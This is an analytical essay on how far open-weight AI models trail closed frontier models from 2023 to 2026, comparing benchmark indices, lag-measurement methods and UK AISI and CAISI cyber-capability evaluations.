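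Reading the intervals separately exaggerates the uncertainty, because errors in the scores tend to be correlated. A change in the data that raises Kimi K2.6's score may also raise Gemini 3 Pro's. Epoch AI accounts for this with a bootstrap. Many times over, it draws benchmark scores at random from its collection, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the whole index. It then compares the two models within each refit.

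Epoch AI then counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous because an open model can "match" a closed model that is very probably better. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro but failed it against the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag on release would be 4.3 months instead of five. If it also passed against GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag would be less than two and a half months.

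Epoch AI's average lag for January to May 2026 is four months under the generous rule, but six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. Noisier scores also shorten the lag under the generous rule, so an open model with few test results can appear to have caught up only because its score is uncertain.

Epoch AI averages the lag over days, including those between releases, when the lag grows. By the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind on release and 191 days behind by 28 May, because no better open model had appeared. Raschka's release-day lags should therefore be shorter than Epoch AI's, even if both used the same scores.

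### Why months can shrink while points do not

Suppose the closed frontier rises steadily by $p$ points a year, and the best open model is always where the frontier was $L$ years ago. The frontier has gained $pL$ points in that time, so

$$G=pL$$

The lag in years is the score gap divided by the number of points the frontier gains per year. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. A 7-point gap is a lag of 14 months at 6 points a year and 6 months at 14 points a year.

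If open models stay six months behind while frontier progress speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, the score gap grows from 3 points to 7.

The formula works well for Kimi K2.6, whose gap of 6.1 points at 14 points a year implies a lag of 5.3 months, close to the five months found by pairing. It fits Epoch AI's averages less well. Their average gap of eight points implies a lag of about seven months at the same pace, but their average lag is four months. The mismatch comes mostly from the matching rule, since Epoch AI calculates the score gap from best estimates but counts near-ties as matches when it calculates the lag. Dividing eight points by four months would suggest that the frontier gains two points a month, well above the measured pace of about 1.2.

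### Errors that make open models look closer

Benchmark questions on the public web can get into a model's training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score too high. This can happen to both open-weight and closed models, so it distorts the lag only if it affects one group more. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and says its estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. Researchers can check for this by comparing the lag on public and private tests, or by using questions written after the models finished training.

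Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without having seen its questions, by training it on many similar tasks and releasing whichever version scores best. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more than closed developers. Keeping the questions private only partly helps, because developers can still train on the same kind of problem. New types of test are more revealing, as are rankings based on real work, such as the one that put Kimi K3.1 Pro in 13th place.

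Saturated tests hide differences between the top models. On the S-shaped curve, going from 97% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 75%, but the score rises by only two points. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can easily be larger than that. Very hard tests also hide differences, because every model scores close to zero. As *a benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally difficult is sensitive only to models near that level. Spreading the difficulty widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. If both models in a pair score above 90% or below 10%, the test is little help in measuring the lag.

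### Errors that make them look further behind

Evaluations can understate what an open model can do. On practical tasks, a model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes back the results. If the evaluator built the scaffold around a closed model, an open one may get the command format wrong or reach its token limit before finishing. A score far below the one the developer reported is a warning sign. But the developer may have exaggerated, so the evaluator should try another scaffold before deciding which score to believe.

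The choice of host can also distort the lag, because any company can run an open model, while customers usually get a closed one from its developer or an approved partner. Some hosts compress the weights to save memory, and others make mistakes in the software. Epoch AI's records include runs of Chinese open models through outside companies, namely Fireworks, Together, Novita and Chutes. Sending the same questions to several hosts and to the developer's own service will expose a faulty host.

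That check is difficult with private tests, because the owner may not want to send secret questions to the developer. Private tests therefore reduce errors from contamination but make errors from bad hosting harder to catch. If the lag is longer on private tests than on public ones, bad hosting, rather than contamination, may explain some of the difference.

Luck usually favours the closed side, because the first model to pass a given score has often scored above its true ability, and the side with more models in the test has more chances of such a score. If five closed and two open models have the same ability, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one ECI point (about right for Kimi K2.6 in September), the top-scoring closed model will on average score 1.2 points too high and the top-scoring open model 0.6 points too high. At the current pace, that difference adds about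 two weeks to the measured lag. Retesting the two top scorers on new questions would remove most of it.

### Errors that can go either way

Developers' self-reported scores tend to overstate how well their models perform. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch AI's own test runs, which used a consistent set-up, with results from outside sources, which often did not. If the open models' scores come mainly from their developers and the closed models' scores from independent testers, the calculated lag will be too short. If the sources are reversed, it will be too long. Recalculating the lag with only independent results shows how much the source of the scores affects it.

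Missing models can also make the lag look too short or too long. If the first closed model to reach a level never took the test, the lag is measured from a later model and comes out too short. It comes out too long if the missing model is the first open one to match that level. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public results, and laboratories may keep their strongest ones private. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released four days after Kimi K2.6, had no ECI score in May, so it could have been the best open model. By September it had a score of 149.2, below Kimi K2.6. Readers can check a pair by listing the major models released shortly before each of the two and asking whether any of them could have reached the level first.

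Finally, the measured gap depends on how much computation each model spends on an answer. Many models have adjustable effort settings, and OpenAI sells Pro versions that work longer on each problem. In the May data, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.6 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.4. Excluding OpenAI's Pro versions reduces Kimi K2.6's score gap on release from 6.1 points to 5.0. Epoch AI's table doesn't show how much effort matters, because it gives every setting of a model the same score. GPT-5.5, for example, has 158.2 at both its lowest and highest settings. A fairer comparison would plot each model's score against its cost per task. At equal cost, open models would probably look closer to closed ones, since they tend to be cheaper. That comparison would help a buyer, but a government worried about the most dangerous thing a model can do would want both kinds tested at full effort.

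## What general tests show from 2023 to 2026

### Catching up with GPT-4

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, call its 70-billion-weight version the first open model to approach the frontier. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it was about level with the older GPT-3.5. Cloutier and colleagues compared the two on four tests from the period, covering school arithmetic, short programming exercises, trivia and a harder version of MMLU. They scaled each test so that the best score of the era was 100, then averaged the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9, so MMLU alone had made Llama 2 look much closer to GPT-3.5 than it was.

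GPT-4 was even further ahead. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, it scores 126.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Llama 2 scores 113.1. That 13-point gap is well above the average gap of eight points in early 2026.

Over the next year, open-weight developers closed most of this gap. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In November, TIME reported on a new Epoch AI study that found the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

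Raschka puts the same model, Llama 3.1, only 71 days behind. The 16 months run from the release of GPT-4, which Llama 3.1 slightly outscored, and the 71 days run from the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which it about matched. The two figures differ so much because the closed frontier moved very little between those releases, which is also why Kimi K2.6 has lags of both eight months and five. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster. Comparing the 16 months with a recent release-day lag would show a dramatic narrowing, but most of it would come from switching between the two ways of counting.

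By the summer of 2024 the score gap was very small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI measured 51% for the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 56% for Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of about three points on each. Llama 2 had scored 25%, about the same as guessing.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI reopened the gap on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. In the scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, those releases increased the best closed model's lead over Llama 3.1 405B from two ECI points to almost nine. Epoch AI's GPQA results also show the jump. The full version of o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's tests, by 20 percentage points on GPQA and by 29 on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics set.

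DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and estimates of how far behind it was vary a great deal:

- On the ECI, the first closed model to reach its level was o1-preview, which gives a lag of three and a half months.
- Cloutier and colleagues treat it as matching GPT-4o (94.1 against 95.5 on their composite), which makes it seven and a half months behind.
- *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, pairs it with Claude 3 Opus and gets 9.8 months, the widest lag in its whole series.

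Twenty-five days after V3, which was not a reasoning model, DeepSeek released one called DeepSeek-R1. It came out 130 days after o1-preview, and Raschka's figures imply that it had caught up with that model. But Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind o1 on their reasoning tests, which include competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. They instead date the catch-up to DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Even by their measurements, open developers started much closer behind in reasoning models than they had been in 2023, when Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo.

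### How the gap moved during 2025

Epoch AI's scores show the gap on particular dates. The July 2024 row uses the October 2025 edition of the scores, and the other rows use the May 2026 edition.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | GPT-4 (126.0) | Llama 2-70B (113.1) | 12.8 |
| 23 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Llama 3.1 405B (128.1) | 2.0 |
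| 26 December 2024 | o1 (142.8) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 9.7 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Qwen3-235B (145.8) | 4.2 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 7.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 7.8 |

Each score could be off by several points, so a change of one or two points means little. Larger changes are less likely to be due to this error. The gap fell by more than half between December 2024 and August 2025, even though the August figure is for the day OpenAI released GPT-5, when the gap should have been unusually wide. It then nearly doubled by December 2025.

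The gap changed more smoothly when measured by users' votes. Closed models led by a very large margin on Chatbot Arena in 2023. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), open and closed models then scored about the same for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and later Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead.

In October 2025 Epoch AI published an average lag of three months, with an average score gap of about seven ECI points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The three-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, which includes nearly all the period covered by the November 2024 study that found a lag of "about a year". Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the lag fell by three quarters. If open models had been a year behind through 2023 and 2024 by the same measure, the average could hardly have been three months.

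The two estimates cannot show a trend, and they probably conflict because they use different rules for counting a match. The 2024 study measured how long an open model took to reach a particular closed model's level. Epoch AI's later studies count an open model as caught up if the closed one is not significantly better. Llama 3.1 405B was only two points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well within the uncertainty, so under the later rule it probably counts as level with the frontier for a while.

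### From Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or six months under its stricter rule. The score gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of seven to eleven, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI describes this as slightly larger than the gap in its October study, but the comparison is again loose because the new estimate covers five months and the October one covers nearly three years. Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of the general lag by early December.

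The gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index narrowed over about the same period. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported on 30 April that GPT-5.5 led with 60 points and that the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, had 54. A year earlier the gap had been about 13 points, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35 and an updated DeepSeek-V3 at 22. Around the start of 2026 it had been nine, between GPT-5.2 at 51 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 at 42.

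The lags on this index are short when converted into time. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* examined the 23 open models that had each beaten every earlier open model. The lag peaked with DeepSeek-V3 and has since fallen to between about two and three and a half months. The smallest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's September score of 149.2 is just below that of GPT-5, a model more than eight months older, so the lag for this one model is over six months longer on that scale.

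Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, give each era its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model. In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo about 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to it. In the reasoning era, the updated R1 matched o1 in 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

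Using different tests for each era avoids judging 2023 models on questions that none of them could answer. But the trend has only three points, so it depends heavily on each one. The open model Llama 3-70B had already beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, by 38% to 30%, and using that date would cut the first era's figure to under 14 months. The last point depends on starting the agentic era with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks later and did better on the same tests, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With those two substitutions, the series becomes 14, 8.5 and 6 months, so the gap still shrinks but no longer halves from one era to the next.

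The leading closed developers were also releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues give the average interval between frontier releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing their catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4, 2.1 and 2.9 releases. Open developers caught up with a given model sooner in each era, but by then the closed developers had released about as many newer models as before.

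Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 rejected the view that K3 had closed the gap, although its benchmark results looked level with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, then seven days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. Cloutier and colleagues conceded that K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own composite measure, but still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. Raschka estimates that K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights were released, which suggests it had matched GPT-5.5.

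Then the gap widened again. 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagship models in September and October, while Chinese developers released only smaller, faster ones. By late October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced the gap to three points. Willison observed that no open-weight model, or soon-to-be open one, had scored so close to the frontier before.

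On 3 December Raschka calculated that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level at the start of September. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, at a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index used for these figures is estimated from the firm's tests using item response theory, with each model at its highest-scoring effort setting.

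K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the closed frontier, and Ergo was 45 points behind. K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Fable 5.1, so the closed frontier had risen by roughly 31 points in the three months since September. It had risen by no more than about 14 points in the three months before that. A three-month lag therefore meant a much larger difference in capability in December 2026 than it did in the summer.

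One report suggests that K3.1 Pro is further behind the leaders on newer tests. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the first to use mostly private datasets. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the model 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leaders. If that is correct, the switch to private tests and the new closed models released in November together erased most of the catch-up. But 佘's figures imply the same score of 46, 12 points behind the leader, for the older Kimi K3 in October, so the outlet may have confused the two models and its number is too doubtful to rely on much.

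The main estimates look like this side by side:

| Published | Source and scale | Lag | Score gap | Models or period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | About 12 months | Not given | Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match GPT-4 |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months on average | 7 | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| Apr 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Not given | 6 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro against GPT-5.5 |
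| May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | 4 months on average (6 on the strict rule) | 8 | January to May 2026 |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | None (equal scores) | GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 |
| Aug 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues, agentic composite | 4.8 and 6 months | None (open model ahead) | Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 93 days | 31 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
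| Dec 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 177 days | 45 | Amazon Ergo |

### The evidence that the gap has grown

A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

Its method treats each benchmark separately, so it doesn't need a combined index. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. Each lag is one data point, dated to the open model's release, which avoids the bias from closed models that are still unmatched. They collected about 110 lags and drew smoothed trend lines through them,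 separately for public and private tests.

The threshold method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's release-day comparison, even from identical scores. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored 40% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it would have crossed several thresholds at once. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first to cross some of them, five months earlier, and Grok 4 the first to cross lower ones, nine and a half months earlier. The study would record both gaps. Raschka's method would count only the gap to the first closed model to reach 40%, which would be about five months at most. The choice of method explains part of the difference between the study's results and Raschka's, but it can't explain why private tests give longer lags than public ones, because the study treats both the same way.

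Many benchmarks lack results for some major models, so the researchers had to decide whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements, then reviewed them and overruled some, always to accept a data point that Claude had rejected. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the data. Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. Only six of the 17 benchmarks have a single independent tester that runs every model in a comparable way, without major caveats: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, a mock mathematics olympiad exam, METR's time horizons, SimpleBench and WeirdML, which the researchers run. Closed models also get more chances to cross a threshold by luck, since most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

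Some of the "private" tests are not fully private either. OpenAI has had access to some of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC Prize has to send its semi-private questions to closed models through their developers' interfaces. Both could inflate closed models' scores and so exaggerate the lag. Testers use outside hosting to keep their questions secret, and this may also have lowered Chinese models' scores.

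The researchers attribute the difference to contamination and tuning, which they say raise open models' scores on public tests more than closed models' scores. Epoch AI suspects the same. This is plausible, since a company that gives away its weights depends on published scores to get attention, while OpenAI and Anthropic have many business customers to tell them what doesn't work. The researchers speculate that, if they are right, the lag in ordinary work could be longer than even the private tests suggest, because developers can tune to those as well.

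Hosting faults and leaks to closed developers could account for some of the four-month difference, but only a large and consistent effect could account for all of it. These problems also wouldn't explain why the lag grew on public tests, which have no secret questions to leak.

The growth in the lag since January 2025 is less certain than the public-private difference, because R1 was an exceptional release and any series that begins with it begins at the most favourable point for open models. A month earlier, with DeepSeek-V3, *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the widest lag in its record. The study's data also stop before the releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which are most of the evidence for a recent narrowing. Raschka's release-day lags of 130 days for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro include no model from the year and a half between R1 and K3. The study and Raschka's figures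 could both be right if open models fell further behind after R1 and then recovered in the second half of 2026.

### Coding, mathematics, images and long tasks

In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on the 6th. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at that point, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The results, given as percentages of tasks solved, show how much the lag varies by subject.

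| Test | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 87.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 58.3 |

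Kimi beat both closed models on one mathematics test and came second on the other. In science it scored between them. On general knowledge all four models scored within three points of one another, so that test barely distinguishes them. But in software repair Kimi was more than ten points behind Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. These results are consistent with the idea that open developers had copied the methods of the first reasoning models well but were slower to match closed developers in agentic work, where a model carries out a task through many steps.

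Open models improved quickly on the software problems. R1 solved a quarter of them in January 2025, and by November an open model could solve more than half. By October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot's own figures. Six months earlier, on the older Terminal-Bench Hard, Artificial Analysis had measured 43–46% for the three leading open models and 61% for GPT-5.5. These are different tests, and K3.1 Pro trailed by 30 points on the scientific version of Terminal-Bench, so its result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may not hold more generally.

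The April results were just as lopsided on the hardest academic reasoning tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the three open models scored 34–36%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the open models scored 4–12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%. GPT-5.5 thus solved more than twice as many of these problems as any of the open models, although the overall gap was six index points.

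Open models are also more likely to make things up. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience index combines factual knowledge and hallucination, meaning confident wrong answers, into one score. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored +6, compared with +20 for GPT-5.5 and +33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached +18 in July. Most of the improvement came from more correct answers, which rose from 33% to 46% of questions. Kimi K3's hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%.

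Some of the longest lags between open and closed models are in visual reasoning. In Epoch AI's furniture test, models answer questions on 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ARC-AGI-2 after the model's release in April 2026. It scored 46%, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two and a half months older, and 79% for GPT-5.5. The two closed models scored about six points lower in CAISI's set-up than in ARC Prize's official results, so DeepSeek's score may be low too, but a similar reduction for all three models would not explain gaps of 17 and 33 points.

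There is little evidence on long tasks, and it is old. METR measured a time horizon of just under an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. METR's tasks are private, and this lag is consistent with the one the 17-benchmark study found on private tests.

### Was the gap narrowing?

Whether the gap narrowed before 2025 depends on where the period ends. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight models narrowed the score gap a great deal on the ECI, GPQA and Cloutier and colleagues' composite, partly because closed developers spent that time making GPT-4 cheaper. Within two months of Llama 3.1 405B's release, OpenAI's o1 reopened much of the gap. Epoch AI's figure of "about a year" fairly describes how long open developers took to match a major closed model in this period, but not how far behind their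 best models were at release.

The measures disagree about whether the gap narrowed in 2025. The Intelligence Index gap shrank from 13 points in the spring to nine around the end of the year, and chat users saw little difference between the two kinds of model. The ECI gap shrank until August and then grew back to nearly eight points. The 17-benchmark study found that open models fell further behind on both public and private tests. Open models improved greatly, especially at coding, but so did closed ones. The evidence suggests that open models kept pace with closed ones, but doesn't show that they were steadily catching up.

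In 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to six months on broad, mostly public tests, and probably by eight to ten months on private ones. On the Progress Index, the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But both models come from one company, and the newer one was already 93 days behind by 3 December. To show that the gap has narrowed for good, open developers would need to stay this close through several releases of closed models, and on tests whose questions they haven't seen.

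## What the AI Security Institute has measured

The British government predicted in 2023 that open-weight models would stay behind closed ones, but it had no figure for the gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, put the lag at four to eight months. The government planned to use the report to inform policy and guide its work with AI developers, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In 2026 AISI published tests of its own, which covered only cyber ability, meaning how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

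### Two outside data sets, two answers

Most of the Trends Report is based on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of more than 30 advanced models, but the chapter on open models relies on external data. AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. The lag was eight months on METR's time horizons, which are based on tasks in software, machine learning, cyber security and reasoning.

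Both figures measure how long open models took to match closed ones. They will tend to be too short if AISI left out the closed models that had not yet been matched when the data ended in the third quarter of 2025. But the eight-month figure may be too long. AISI calls it an upper bound, probably because METR had tested few open models, so an untested one could have reached the same level earlier.

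The range "four to eight months" therefore combines results from two tests, and is not a margin of error around six. AISI suggested two reasons why the results differ. Developers who are behind the leaders may tune their models harder for well-known benchmarks, in which case the four-month figure understates the gap. Or open models may be worse at long tasks in particular, in which case both figures could be right for different kinds of work. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, because METR's tasks are both longer and less public than the tests in the Intelligence Index.

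### The headline and the chapter

The UK AI Security Institute wrote in the executive summary that the gap "has narrowed over the past two years". The chapter gives a more careful account, in which the gap narrowed for a year and a half, until January 2025, and then changed in different ways depending on the test.

The two statements are compatible, because a gap that shrank until January 2025 and then stayed the same would still be smaller in late 2025 than in late 2023. But the chapter doesn't support the idea that open models were still gaining when AISI published the headline, which is what most people who read only the headline would assume.

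The choice of dates also makes the reported narrowing look larger, because the year and a half runs from Llama 2, a low point for open models, to DeepSeek-R1, a high point. AISI called the future of the gap uncertain and said it was working on a more precise estimate that would combine several sources.

### AISI's own tests

In July 2026 UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. AISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. Each was a candidate for the best open-weight model in cyber when it came out.

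One set of tests had 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for those with about one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

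At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's chart slightly differently and places DeepSeek-V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. Its backward-looking lag would remain five months on that reading, because Opus 4.5 would still be the first closed model to have reached its level. Comparing it with GPT-5 instead would give a lag of eight and a half months.

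The other tests were cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. AISI gave detailed results for one, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model in cyber ability. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

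AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was at least seven months behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 better indicates the risk, because anyone looking for the most capable downloadable model would have chosen it.

These results also help to separate the two explanations in the Trends Report. AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tests, so developers can hardly tune their models to them. Yet GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short tasks, no more than the lag AISI had found on the much more public Intelligence Index. The lag grew as the tasks became longer, which favours the explanation that open models are particularly weak at long tasks, at least in cyber security. The evidence is limited, though, because AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it gives them less weight. It also can't tell whether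 a run stalled because the model lacked the skill for the next step or because it could no longer keep a long plan going.

### Narrower in months

AISI compared the four-to-seven-month lag with internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which were six to ten months behind closed models. The lag on the short tasks has clearly shortened, since four and five months are both below the earlier range. The lag of nearly seven months on The Last Ones falls within that range, so it does not clearly show an improvement. The 2026 figures also cover only two models.

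Part of the narrowing may be due to faster progress at the frontier. AISI estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If task length doubles every $d$ months and open models are $L$ months behind, the best closed model can complete tasks longer than the best open model can by a factor of

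$$2^{L/d}$$

If open models lag by eight months, the middle of AISI's 2025 range, and the length of task models can manage doubles every eight months, closed models can manage tasks twice as long as open ones can. With a lag of five and a half months, the middle of the 2026 range, and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they can manage tasks about 2.3 times as long. On this rough calculation, the lag in months shrank, but the relative gap in task length did not.

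An outside study found almost the same factor. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 cyber tasks and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. It also found that the length of tasks models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as open models could.

### Kimi K3 and a frontier that had just jumped

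On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's cyber ability. They concluded that it performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). This appears at first to contradict the narrower gap that AISI had just reported.

The agencies used two tests. One, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Its 41 tasks are based on recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's most serious outcome on any task, while the best closed models reached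 it on an average of 20.

The other test was The Last Ones. The table adds two closed models from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which reports AISI's April results.

| Model | Type | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 |
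| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, as of July 2026 | Closed | Various | 28.5 |

Until April 2026, the best average in AISI's tests was 16 steps. AISI described the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April as some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. Kimi K3 would have had the highest average in March, but by July it was 11.5 steps behind the best closed model because closed models had improved so much.

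The two findings are compatible because the cyber study measured a time lag and the joint assessment measured a score gap. A jump in frontier performance widens the score gap immediately, but it doesn't change when closed models reached a given earlier level.

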